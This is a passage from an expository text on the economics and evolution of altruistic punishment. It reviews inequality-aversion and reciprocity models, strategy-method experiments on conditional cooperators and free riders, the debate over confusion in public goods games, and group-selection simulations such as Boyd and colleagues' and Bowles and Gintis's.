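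As Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge, an equilibrium model of this kind also can't explain how contributions rise or fall over ten periods. It takes the mix of α and β in the population as given, so it doesn't explain where the enforcers come from. Closing a payoff gap may satisfy an enforcer, but selection acts on material payoffs, and an enforcer who has to punish still earns less than the second-order free riders. Evolutionary models like that of Bowles and Gintis address how such a mix could evolve and last.

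### Punishment that leaves the gap as it was

If people punish in order to reduce inequality, they should stop when punishment cannot reduce it. *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) tested this with a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma played once. When two players cooperated and one defected, the cooperators earned 24 tokens each and the defector earned 44. In one condition, each token a player spent on punishment took 2.5 tokens from a defector. In the other it took only 1, so a player could not narrow the gap with a defector by punishing.

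When removing one token from the defector costs the punisher one token, a cooperator who spends 8 tokens ends with 16 against the defector's 36. The gap is still 20 tokens, and the punisher is also 8 tokens behind the other cooperator. No value of α makes this worthwhile. Yet 28 of the 47 cooperators in this condition (60 percent) punished defectors, compared with 68 percent when punishment was cheaper. Those who punished took about 8 tokens from the defector in both conditions, so they spent roughly 2.5 times as much when the price was high. Price affected punishment much less than Egas and Riedl's results would suggest.

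Many defectors punished too when it cost them less than it took from their target. In that case, 34 percent of them punished cooperators and 40 percent punished other defectors. When punishing cost as much as it took, only one defector out of 46 punished anybody. The defectors apparently wanted to get further ahead, the motive that Fehr and Schmidt had left out. Falk and colleagues concluded that the cooperators mainly wanted to retaliate against people who had treated them unfairly.

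Subjects in both conditions had to decide in advance whom they would punish for each combination of choices the others might make, which might have led them to punish more than they would have after seeing the real choices. Falk and colleagues tested this with 102 more subjects, who decided after seeing what the others had done. About the same share of cooperators punished defectors, and their punishment was almost twice as severe. The test used only the lower price of punishment, but it gives no reason to think that deciding in advance had increased punishment.

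Fehr and Schmidt had partly anticipated the objection. They noted that their formula does not specify why people dislike having less than others, so α could also stand for resentment of bad intentions. This defence works in games where punishing a culprit also narrows the gap, but not where punishment costs the punisher as much as it costs the culprit, because the formula then rules out punishment for every α.

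### Kindness and intention

Other economists built the wish to retaliate into the utility function itself. In the model of Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, a player's utility is

own payoff + ρ × kindness × response.

The weight ρ measures how much the player cares about reciprocity. Kindness is the player's payoff minus the other person's, multiplied by an intention factor. When the player has the lower payoff, this factor is 1 if the other person could reasonably have treated the player better, and can be as low as 0 if not. The response is the change that the player makes to the other person's payoff. Kindness is negative after an unkind act, and the response is negative when the player punishes. Their product is then positive, so punishing raises the player's utility.

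The cooperator has 24 tokens and the defector has 44, so the defector's kindness toward the cooperator is −20. Each token taken from the defector therefore adds 20ρ to the cooperator's utility. If taking a token costs the cooperator one token, the cooperator punishes when ρ is above 0.05. This decision doesn't depend on whether punishment narrows the gap between their payoffs.

Unlike inequality aversion, the intention factor can also explain why responders reject the same unequal offer more often when the proposer could have split the money equally. In a simplified ultimatum game, a proposer could keep 8 and offer 2, or choose one alternative. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 percent of responders rejected the offer of 2, compared with 27 percent when the alternative was to keep 2 and offer 8. The offer and the payoffs from rejecting it were the same in both games, so a responder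 who cared only about the final amounts should have treated them alike.

Falk and Fischbacher cite experiments in which a random device chose the offer, so there was nobody to blame. Responders accepted low offers far more often than when a person chose, but some still rejected the most unequal ones. The model therefore lets the intention factor stay above zero when the other person had no choice, with a value that varies between people.

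Accounting for intentions makes a model more realistic but harder to use. To judge whether an act was kind, players must form beliefs about what the other person expected them to do in return. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out mainly because they wanted to analyse groups, and the theory available to them covered only two-person games.

Fehr and Gächter's basic account still holds if punishers are motivated by retaliation rather than inequality aversion, since a selfish player needs to know only that somebody will punish, not why. Retaliation may also make a lone punisher more effective. Someone who wants to hurt a free rider has no reason to stop at two points just to avoid widening the gap with the other contributors. If ρ is large enough, one such person would pay the 4 tokens for three points, and three selfish players who knew this would each do better by contributing.

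## Whether cooperating and punishing form one trait

In most models of strong reciprocity, the same people cooperate and punish. In Falk and Fischbacher's utility function, a single weight, ρ, sets how strongly a player returns kindness and punishes unkindness. Fehr and Schmidt gave each player two separate weights, α and β, but when they estimated how many groups would contain enough enforcers, they assumed that anyone with a high α also has a high β. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) points out that evolutionary models typically contain selfish types, cooperators who don't punish, and reciprocators who do both, but nobody who punishes without also being a willing cooperator.

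Fehr and Gächter's data seem to support the assumption, since most of the punishment went from higher contributors to lower ones. But contributions made under threat of punishment don't reliably show how willing people are to cooperate. A selfish player may contribute out of fear of punishment, and a willing cooperator may contribute little because they expect little from the others. A proper test has to measure willingness to cooperate separately from these fears and expectations.

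### The strategy method

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play the public goods game once, with Fehr and Gächter's payoffs and no punishment. Each subject made an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table showing what they would contribute for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. Economists call this the strategy method, because subjects state a complete plan instead of a single move.

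A die roll then picked one member of each group. That person's table determined their contribution, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, and the chosen person had written 5 in the row for an average of 6, that person contributed 5. Any row could count, so subjects had a reason to take all of them seriously.

With the table, subjects don't have to guess what the others will give. Someone who writes 15 in the row for 15 gives up 9 tokens, knowing what the others have done and that there will be no later round. A selfish person who understands the game should write zero in every row, and 13 of the 44 subjects did. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others, though only four of them matched the others exactly. When conditional cooperators did not match exactly, they mostly gave less,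 and only 12 percent of their entries were above the others' average. Six more subjects roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

Even exact matching can't sustain contributions in a group with one free rider. Suppose three players in a group of four each contribute the average of what the other three gave in the previous period, and the fourth always contributes nothing. If the three start at 10 tokens each, their contributions fall to 6.7, then 4.4, then 3.0.

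Later, Weber and colleagues found similar shares in two measurements in Nottingham, and *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation study, found similar shares in its control group.

| Study | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Weber and colleagues, first study | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Weber and colleagues, second study | 56% | 28% | 17% |
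| *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Weber and colleagues define conditional cooperators broadly. Their rule includes someone who writes zero in 20 rows and one token in the last. They repeated their analysis with a stricter rule and got the same results.

A table of averages also can't show whether people respond to differences among the others' contributions. A four-player game has 9,261 combinations of what the others might contribute, far too many to ask about. In *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, Cheung (2012) reduced the game to three players and four possible contributions, and asked 123 students in Australia about all ten resulting combinations. They contributed less when the others' contributions were unequal, even if the average was the same. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts this kind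 of drop, because an inequality-averse player will match only the lower of the two contributions.

### Free riders who punish

Weber and colleagues used the table to sort 184 students into types. They gave the students no feedback, put them into new groups of four and had them play once more. In some sessions the students could not punish. In others they saw what each member had contributed and could spend up to 5 tokens punishing each one, with each token taking 2 from the target. Weber and colleagues predicted that free riders would contribute only when punishment was possible, and that they would never punish.

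They were right about the contributions. Without punishment, free riders contributed 1.9 tokens on average and conditional cooperators 7.4. With punishment, free riders contributed nearly as much as conditional cooperators.

They were wrong about the punishment. In a second study, with 272 new subjects, they also varied the price of punishing. Each subject drew a price at random after everyone had contributed, so the price could not have affected the contributions. The percentages below show what share of each type punished someone who had contributed less than they had.

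| Tokens taken per token spent | Conditional cooperators who punished | Free riders who punished | Average spent by conditional cooperators | Average spent by free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first study) | 44% | 57% | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| 3 (second study) | 60% | 71% | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 (second study) | 29% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.68 |

None of the differences between the types is statistically significant. The samples were small (46 people for the shares in the first study and 79 for each price in the second), so the studies could have missed a modest difference. But free riders punished at least as much as conditional cooperators in every comparison, which makes it unlikely that they really punish much less.

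Some free riders punished even when each unit they spent took only one unit from the target. Punishment at that price can't narrow the payoff gap, so they were not only trying to catch up. Both types punished less at this price, and only 29 percent of conditional cooperators punished at all, about half the share that Falk and colleagues found among cooperators in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

Both types also reported more anger the further another member's contribution fell below their own. Weber and colleagues think that once people have contributed, whether from goodwill or from fear, they resent those who haven't, and that even people willing to exploit others dislike being exploited.

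That explanation covers only some free riders. No one can contribute less than a person who contributes nothing, so the percentages cover only free riders who had contributed something, probably because they feared punishment. We can learn little from them about people who keep free riding despite the threat. When the rest of the group contributed a lot, conditional cooperators became more likely to punish a low contributor and free riders became less likely to, so some free riders may have been leaving punishment to others after all.

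Many people classified as free riders by the strategy method differ from the selfish players in the models. They contribute as self-interested players would, giving much more when they can be punished, but they also pay to punish others in a one-shot game, which an agent who cared only about their own payoff would never do.

### Other games, other measures

The ultimatum game had been important evidence for strong reciprocity, because responders give up money to punish an unfair proposer. If they do this out of a general preference for fairness, they should also treat others well. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, tested this by having people play several games. These included the dictator game, where one player divides money and the other has no say, and the trust game, where one player sends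 money to another, who may send some back. They found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and behaving generously in the other games, including rewarding trust.

Yamagishi and colleagues think responders reject a low offer because accepting it would mean taking an inferior position. Results from the impunity game fit this idea. In that game, a responder who rejects an offer loses the money but the proposer keeps their share, so rejection doesn't punish anyone or make the outcome more equal. *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (2009) reports that responders often reject unfair offers anyway.

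A lack of correlation can also arise when a sample mixes two kinds of people whose scores offset each other. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) divided 263 people who had rejected unfair offers by whether they would also pay to punish in a game where they were only bystanders. The 144 who did averaged 0.35 on a scale of prosocial behaviour on which the average person scored zero. All 263 averaged 0.04, which implies about −0.33 for the other 119. So some people do seem to both treat others well and punish on behalf of others. A study of ultimatum rejections alone would mix them with people who reject unfair offers out of spite or pride.

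Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) measured a wider range of behaviour in more than 1,400 people. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and still did about four months later. Peysakhovich and colleagues called this stable tendency to pay to benefit others a "cooperative phenotype". Cooperation was uncorrelated with punishing people who broke norms, so punishment was not part of the phenotype. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017) confirmed that cooperation is stable across settings and over time in more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

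Evidence from outside these games also suggests that cooperating and punishing do not form one trait. In a German household survey that Szolnoki and Perc (2013) cite in *Correlation of positive and negative reciprocity fails to confer an evolutionary advantage*, people's positive and negative reciprocity varied independently. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found in *Is costly punishment altruistic?* that adults who had been extraordinarily altruistic in real life rejected unfair ultimatum offers no more often than other people. One questionnaire measure of altruism did predict rejection, but the extraordinary altruists did not score higher on it than others.

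### Cooperating with computers

All evidence from the strategy method assumes that subjects understood the game. Suppose a subject wrongly believes that they earn the most by contributing more when others contribute more. Out of pure self-interest, they would enter higher contributions in the table for higher contributions by others, and the experimenter would classify them as a conditional cooperator.

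Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had subjects play with computers, which don't benefit from contributions, so there is no point in being fair to them. The subjects still divided into the same types as before. About half cooperated conditionally, and these players misunderstood the game more often than others did, as *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* also notes. Burton-Chellew and colleagues concluded that much apparent fair-mindedness could come from misunderstanding how to earn money.

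Wang and colleagues replied in 2024 with *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Their subjects had to answer control questions correctly before playing. The researchers then asked what someone seeking to maximise their own benefit should contribute if the others had contributed 30 in total. The correct answer is zero, and by this measure only 2.5 percent of subjects in one experiment and 4 percent in the other misunderstood the game.

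But 74 percent of subjects in the second experiment wrongly answered Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question, which was whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute (it doesn't). Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, argue that anyone who understands the game should get both questions right. They suggest that some subjects think their own contribution can influence what the others contribute in the same round. That mistake doesn't easily explain a rising contribution table, because each row states what the others have already given. Still, so many wrong answers are hard to dismiss, and Wang and colleagues' own subjects still showed a rising pattern when they played with computers.

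Strømland and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment with 2,042 participants, about 40 percent of whom got a question like Wang and colleagues' wrong even after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström, who worked on that experiment, also note in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback, so they could not show that better instruction had removed the confusion.

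*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) agrees with Wang and colleagues. Only 2.8 percent of its participants reported that they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results. This is weak evidence, because people who misunderstand a game often don't know it.

Confusion might also explain why contributions fall over time. Subjects usually see both what the others contributed and what they themselves earned, so they could be reacting to free riders or learning that contributing loses money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland. Information about earnings drove the decline. Most participants also showed confusion when their groupmates were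 computers, and most said they were trying to earn money for themselves.

This criticism applies more to cooperation than to punishment. A mistake about how the common project pays could lead someone to contribute, but it doesn't explain why they would spend money to reduce the earnings of the lowest contributor. The criticism also weakens part of Weber and colleagues' comparison. If many of their conditional cooperators were really confused selfish people, conditional cooperators and free riders would appear to punish alike even if genuine conditional cooperators punish more. The free riders' behaviour is harder to attribute to confusion. They wrote zero in all 21 rows, as a selfish person who understands the game should, but still paid to punish.

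### Punishing to get ahead

Some people punish to beat a rival. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, Paál and Bereczkei (2015) had 80 subjects play five rounds of a public goods game without punishment and five with it. Subjects could see everyone's accumulated earnings, and the experimenters paid them by final rank, with much more for first place. Contributions did not recover when punishment became possible, and subjects' contributions had no significant effect on how much they punished or were punished. In the last two rounds, subjects who were behind in earnings punished most.

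When only rank counts, taking a token from a rival can be worth more than keeping one, so this punishment may have been in the punishers' own interest. The experiment shows that people will use the option to punish for a purpose that has nothing to do with norms. It doesn't show that the Zurich subjects were competing, since Fehr and Gächter paid them for what they earned rather than for their rank.

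The defectors in Falk and colleagues' experiment who punished when it was cheap may also have wanted to get ahead. Cheung notes that the same punishment in that experiment took more from a cooperator than from a defector, which could have distorted how often defectors chose each target. When low contributors in Cheung's own experiment punished people who had given as much or more, they did not single out the higher contributors, and they expected to be punished themselves. Neither fact suggests that they were trying to bring down the most generous members.

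### Rewarding, punishing or doing both

If the two behaviours are separate in most people, perhaps combining them gave no advantage. Szolnoki and Perc simulated a population to test this. Their players stand on a square grid and play public goods games in overlapping groups of five. Defectors contribute nothing. Of the three kinds of cooperator, one punishes defectors, one rewards other cooperators and one does both. Rewards and fines are the same size, and giving either one lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more, with occasional mistakes.

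Let γ be the payoff a player gives up to reward or punish all four other members of a group. A player who rewards cooperators and punishes defectors always gives up γ, because every other member is one or the other. A player who only punishes gives up γ/4 for each defector, and nothing once the defectors have gone, but still receives rewards from players who give them. The player who only punishes is therefore a second-order free rider on rewards, and does better than the player who does both.

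Szolnoki and Perc first multiplied contributions by 4.5, enough for cooperators to survive without rewards or fines. Punishers did well over a wide range of conditions, while players who both rewarded and punished survived only when doing so cost almost nothing, about a thousandth of the reward or fine. They then lowered the multiplier to 2.5, at which cooperators die out unless somebody rewards or punishes. Players who did both now survived more often, but mostly as part of a cycle in which they replaced defectors, defectors replaced punishers, and punishers replaced them. The range of conditions in which they coexisted with defectors alone was very narrow.

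The simulation counts against the idea that selection would combine the two behaviours in one trait, though the combination is more viable under harsh conditions. The simulation is less informative about the traits that the experiments measure. All three kinds of cooperator contribute regardless of what the others do, so none of them is a conditional cooperator, and "rewarding" means giving cooperators an extra payoff. The model also leaves out people who punish but do not contribute willingly, the type that Weber and colleagues found.

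### What separate traits would change

The idea that a few punishers discipline selfish players is more plausible if free riders punish too. Suppose that the share of each type that Weber and colleagues found punishing at the three-for-one price held for everyone of that type, and that unclassified people never punished. A free rider grouped with three random people would then face at least one punisher about 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if only conditional cooperators punished.

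But a punisher who doesn't mind exploiting others must also be deterred from free riding. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, one enforcer with an α of 2 and a β of 0.6 could make three selfish players contribute. If that person's β were zero, they would hate being behind but wouldn't mind being ahead. They would free ride, because nobody else in the group would punish them. They would then earn at least as much as everyone else and have no reason to punish. The group needs two such people, each of whom would punish the other for free riding. Full contribution is then an equilibrium again, at the constant price of punishment that Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

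Evolutionary models have a harder problem because they leave out a type that may outcompete reciprocators, the punisher who contributes only under threat. Where free riding would bring punishment, this punisher earns the same as a reciprocator. Where it wouldn't, the punisher keeps what a reciprocator would contribute, and so earns up to 12 tokens more per round in Fehr and Gächter's game. Even if reciprocators survive against selfish players and second-order free riders in a model, they might not survive against punishers of this kind. And if cooperating and punishing vary independently, explaining why people punish free riders doesn't explain why anyone returns a favour to a stranger.

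## How competition between groups can keep punishers in a population

Contributors who leave the punishing to others earn more than punishers, so within a single group punishers should slowly disappear. They could still last if groups that contain them do better than groups that don't. The idea goes back to Darwin, who argued in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Biologists call this process group selection, in which a trait becomes more common because groups with more of it grow faster, survive longer or attract more imitators.

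Most biologists doubt that group selection matters much in nature. Selection between groups requires the groups to differ, and Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that genetic differences between groups rarely last, because migrants carry genes from group to group and selfish individuals do better within every group. Human punishment might be an exception, partly because people copy behaviour as well as inheriting it, and partly because punishing can reduce a person's payoff much less than contributing does.

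### Why a punisher's loss can shrink to almost nothing

Suppose contributing costs 0.2 units and punishing costs 0.2 units multiplied by the share of the group that defects. The losses are as follows.

| Share of the group that defects | Contributor's loss compared with an unpunished defector | Punisher's loss compared with a contributor who doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
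| 2% | 0.2 | 0.004 |

A contributor gives up 0.2 however few people defect, but a punisher loses nothing extra when there is nobody to punish. In *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans*, Gintis, Bowles and colleagues (2003) conclude that even a weak force can preserve punishment where it could not preserve contributing without punishment. This difference helps punishers only once defectors are rare. While defectors are common, a punisher loses a lot by punishing, in addition to what they give up by contributing.

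### When a group may not survive

In *Strong Reciprocity and Human Sociality*, Gintis proposed that groups depend on strong reciprocators in emergencies. In ordinary times, self-interested people may cooperate because the group would expel them for free riding. That threat works only if they expect the group to last. War, disease or famine makes the group's survival doubtful, so self-interested members stop contributing when the group most needs their contributions.

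Gintis and colleagues describe a simulation in which a group had a 95 percent chance of surviving each period in good times and a 25 percent chance in bad times, which came one period in ten. In Fehr and Henrich's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player benefits from cooperating only if the chance of another round is above 40 percent, so a lasting fall from 95 to 25 percent would end cooperation.

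Strong reciprocators punish defectors whether or not there will be another round, so a group with enough of them can keep cooperating through a crisis. Gintis and colleagues add that tools and hunting skills let humans hurt each other badly at little risk to themselves, which other group-living animals cannot do.

Strong reciprocators can spread only if the extra survival of the groups they hold together outweighs what they lose by punishing. Gintis's textbook chapter *Homo reciprocans, Homo egualis, and Other Contributors to the Human Behavioral Repertoire* uses the Price equation, which separates these two effects, to model how the trait evolved.

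Reciprocators don't need to be common to meet this condition. Suppose one person in ten is a reciprocator and people form groups of eight at random. Three reciprocators can keep a group cooperating in a crisis, which raises its chance of survival from 25 to 95 percent. Only about 4 percent of groups have three or more reciprocators, but these groups contain 15 percent of all reciprocators and less than 3 percent of everyone else. After one crisis, reciprocators make up 12.8 percent of the survivors, before accounting for any losses from punishing. Their share still grows if punishing reduces the number of successors they leave by less than about a quarter.

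In groups of 40, the same proportion would be 15 reciprocators, and only about one random group in 300,000 would have that many. In the simulation, the share of reciprocators also settled at a higher level in groups of eight than in groups of 40, and when retaliation did little harm to the retaliator. Gintis and colleagues suggest that the figure for groups of eight might apply to larger groups made up of a few families that pass on the trait, although punishing would then partly benefit relatives.

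The model also relies on self-interest to sustain cooperation in ordinary times. Gintis and colleagues acknowledge that this works badly in large groups, where cooperation can collapse if a single person deviates.

### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd proposed a mechanism that works in ordinary times. People in their model tend to copy whoever earns most, and have a slight tendency to copy the majority. Each member of a group of *N* people first decides whether to contribute. Members can then punish defectors, punish those who failed to punish defectors, and so on for a fixed number of levels. People copy each habit separately, so someone who doesn't punish defectors might still punish others for failing to do so.

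If a share *p* of people have a habit, that share changes in each period by

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*) × (payoff advantage of the habit) + *s* × (2*p* − 1)].

Here *s* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1, and the payoff advantage is on a scale from −1 to 1. The last term is positive when more than half the people have the habit, and pushes the habit's share up further.

Conformity alone is unlikely to sustain contributing. Without punishment, a contributor's payoff advantage is −1, so *s* must be above 0.5 for contributing to persist, even if almost everyone contributes. People who conformed that strongly would never adopt a new practice, however useful it was.

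It takes much less conformity to sustain punishing. Let *e* be the small chance that someone makes a mistake, and *r* the cost of punishing divided by the cost of being punished. The conformity needed to sustain punishment at the last level, *i*, is approximately

*r* × *e* × (*N* × *e*)^(*i* − 1).

With 30 people, a 1 percent chance of a mistake and punishment that lowers the target's payoff three times as much as the punisher's, *s* needs to be about 0.0033 with one level of punishment, 0.001 with two and 0.0003 with three. The required value falls because second-level punishers have to punish only when somebody defects by mistake and somebody else then fails to punish the defection.

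Once conformity keeps people punishing at the last level, people at the level below do better by punishing, because otherwise they get punished themselves. The same happens at each lower level, until defectors face enough punishment to make contributing worthwhile. Gintis and colleagues overstate the result when they write that any amount of conformity is enough with two levels. In Henrich and Boyd's analysis, weaker conformity requires more levels.

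The extra levels of punishment help most when mistakes are rare. In a group of 100 where each member has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake, somebody defects by accident in 63 percent of rounds. Second-level punishing then reduces a punisher's payoff by only about a third less than first-level punishing does.

Even stable punishment may be too mild to make contributing in a person's self-interest. Punishment and conformity together can still keep people contributing, and Henrich and Boyd suggest that this is why Americans pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify.

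Henrich and Boyd describe stable punishment as a genetically maladaptive side effect of conformity. People conform because copying the majority is an easy way to learn many useful things, such as what to eat. This explanation differs from the claim that people mistake strangers for members of a small ancestral group, but both treat punishment as a by-product of something useful.

A group in which nobody contributes or punishes is also stable in this model, so conformity can't explain why cooperation prevails. Henrich and Boyd explain that by group selection. Cooperative groups produce more, so they may grow faster or raise larger armies. Neighbouring groups may also see that they are richer and copy them, which can spread cooperation without any deaths.

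Once a society punishes defectors, genes that make people less likely to forget to contribute may spread, because they help their carriers avoid punishment. Altruistic punishment can therefore help make a disposition to cooperate beneficial to the individual.

### A contest between 128 groups

Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, left out conformity and higher levels of punishment and modelled conflict between groups instead. *Model 11*, an online tutorial, rebuilds their simulation. Each individual is a defector, a contributor or a punisher, and punishers also contribute. The simulation starts with one group made up entirely of punishers and 127 made up entirely of defectors. Each period has five steps.

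1. Contributors and punishers each pay 0.2 to contribute, but fail to do so by mistake 2 percent of the time. Defectors never contribute.
2. Each punisher fines everybody else in the group who did not contribute. In a group of *n* people, a fine takes 0.8/*n* from the target and costs the punisher 0.2/*n*.
3. Each person compares payoffs with one other person, who comes from another group 1 percent of the time. The chance of copying that person's type is their payoff divided by the sum of the two payoffs.
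4. Groups pair off at random, and each pair has a 1.5 percent chance of fighting. If the groups have the same share of defectors, each has an even chance of winning. If one has 20 percentage points fewer, its chance is 60 percent. The loser becomes a copy of the winner.
5. One percent of people switch to another type at random.

In the tutorial's version, everyone starts each period with a payoff of 1. Contributions only help the group win fights; they don't raise anyone's payoff.

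Defectors earn less than contributors when more than a quarter of the group are punishers, because the fines then add up to more than the 0.2 cost of contributing. Punishers also pay to impose the fines, so in a group of only punishers and defectors, they earn more than the defectors only if they make up more than 40 percent of the group.

In a group with no punishers, copying alone would reduce contributors from 90 to 10 percent of the group in about 40 periods. Because of the asymmetry in costs, the same decline in punishers would take more than a thousand periods in a group of punishers and contributors where the only defections are mistakes. A group loses a fight about once every 133 periods on average, which is too rare to preserve contributors in groups without punishers but frequent enough to counter the slow loss of punishers.

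The tutorial's results support this. The table shows the average combined share of contributors and punishers over the second half of a 2,000-period run.

| Setting | Contributors and punishers |
|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 84% |
| Groups of 32 | 70% |
| Groups of 32, no punishment | 10% |
| Groups of 32, no fights | 16% |
| Groups of 32, 5% of comparisons with other groups | 42% |

These are single runs, whereas Boyd and colleagues averaged ten runs for each setting and tested groups of up to 256 people. But the differences are large. Without punishment, the random switching in step 5 alone would keep about 9 percent of people contributing, so fights between groups added almost nothing to that. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) credits Boyd and colleagues with showing that group competition and punishment can together support cooperation that punishment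 cannot sustain within a group.

In the tutorial, cooperation was also higher when fights were more frequent, and it persisted even in groups of 64 when the chance of a fight was 3 percent. If a fine reduced the punisher's payoff as much as the target's, punishers would have to make up more than 62.5 percent of a group, instead of 40 percent, to earn more than the defectors. Their disadvantage relative to second-order free riders would also be four times as large.

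By the end of the tutorial's run with groups of four, most groups contained almost entirely one type. Punishers were only slightly more common than contributors, which makes sense because a group of contributors fights just as well as a group of punishers. But nobody in a group of contributors stops a defector who appears, and as defectors multiply, the group begins to lose fights.

In Boyd and colleagues' model, defectors never change their behaviour to avoid a fine, though many of the selfish players in Zurich apparently did. The model also leaves out people who punish others but contribute only under threat, as some of Weber and colleagues' free riders apparently did. Such people might be rivals to the punishers. A later model of the same problem, in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, explicitly leaves out people who punish without contributing.

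*Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) adds defectors who punish contributors, a form of antisocial punishment. These defectors face the same problem as contributors who punish, because defectors who don't punish also benefit from having fewer contributors around. But if both kinds of punishment are possible, punishment can push a group towards either cooperation or defection.

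### How often one group replaces another

According to *Model 11*, Boyd and colleagues chose a 1.5 percent chance of fighting to match estimates for small-scale societies. Only one of the two groups loses, so a group has a 0.75 percent chance of being replaced in each period. If a period is a year, about 17 percent of groups disappear in a 25-year generation. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographic records of New Guinea to estimate that about 2 to 31 percent of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region. The assumed rate is within that range, though New Guinea may have been more warlike than most places where humans evolved.

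A group can disappear without its members being killed, since they may disband and join the winners. This makes high replacement rates more believable, but it makes the model's fourth step less believable, because in that step the losing group instantly becomes an exact copy of the winning one. Refugees who scattered and kept their old habits would make groups more alike, and could weaken cooperation as extra contact between groups did in the tutorial.

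In related simulations by Gintis and colleagues, behaviour that helped the group but harmed the individual could evolve without supporting institutions only if conflicts were very frequent, groups were small and few people migrated. It evolved more easily when groups could also develop practices such as food sharing, which reduce differences in success between members and so weaken selection against generous people. These practices spread even when they were a burden on the group. Gintis and colleagues conclude that humans' ability to build institutions may have made group selection unusually strong in our species. That is plausible, but people still have to enforce the rules of these institutions, such as a rule that hunters share their meat.

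Rebers and Koopmans (2012) tested parts of the account experimentally in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*. They reasoned that if punishment evolved through competition between groups, people should punish defectors, but not cooperators, more when their group has a rival. Their results matched both predictions. However, a self-interested person might also punish defectors more in a contest if a defector's failure to contribute could make the whole group lose the prize.

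The evidence on whether people pick up these habits from each other is mixed. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten students play a public goods game in which punishment was more effective when more people joined in. In one experiment each group left written advice for the next, and in another some members stayed on. Later groups became better at coordinating their punishment of defectors. But *Model 11* cites a 2014 study by Lamba in which people did not reliably learn cooperative behaviour from others. If people seldom copy cooperation outside the laboratory, the differences between groups that group selection needs would be hard to maintain.

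## The Bowles–Gintis model, in which reciprocators and selfish workers coexist

In 2004 Bowles and Gintis published a model in which groups don't fight. Its selfish agents work harder when they expect punishment, unlike the defectors in Boyd and colleagues' simulation. Bowles and Gintis found that three kinds of agent can persist together: those who work and punish, those who work but leave the punishing to others, and those who work only because they fear punishment.

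Bowles and Gintis's 2000 working paper modeled only two types, reciprocators and non-reciprocators who always shirked. The non-reciprocators left more offspring than the reciprocators, but their group also expelled more of them, and the two effects balanced at a certain mix of types. Everyone who worked was also willing to punish, so the model could not show whether reciprocators would survive alongside second-order free riders, whom the 2004 model adds.

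### Three types and the threat of ostracism

Bowles and Gintis had in mind the mobile hunter-gatherer bands of the 100,000 years before farming. These bands had no government and stored little food, and many of their members were unrelated. In the model, group members work together and share what they produce equally. An agent who works full time produces *b* for the group and loses *c* through the effort, both measured in units of fitness.

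Reciprocators always work, and they punish shirkers. Cooperators always work but never punish, which makes them second-order free riders. Selfish agents never punish, and they work only as much as the risk of punishment makes worthwhile. They are therefore self-interested conditional cooperators, who work more as Reciprocators become more common.

The punishment is ostracism. A band whose members own little and have no fixed home has little to confiscate and nowhere to imprison anyone, but it can expel a member. An ostracised agent lives alone, in what Bowles and Gintis call the pool, until a group has room for a newcomer. Agents in the pool have a fitness of −0.1, so their numbers shrink.

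Each Selfish agent has an estimate, *s*, of how much fitness it would lose if ostracized, and passes this estimate on to its offspring. Agents whose estimate is too low shirk too much and end up in the pool too often, while agents whose estimate is too high work harder than they need to. Selection therefore pushes the estimates towards the true loss, which changes with the number of agents in the pool.

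### How much a Selfish agent shirks

Suppose a Selfish agent shirks a fraction σ of the time, in a group of *n* members of whom a share *r* are Reciprocators. The agent chooses σ to minimise

*c*(1 − σ)² + *s* × *r* × σ + *b*σ/*n*.

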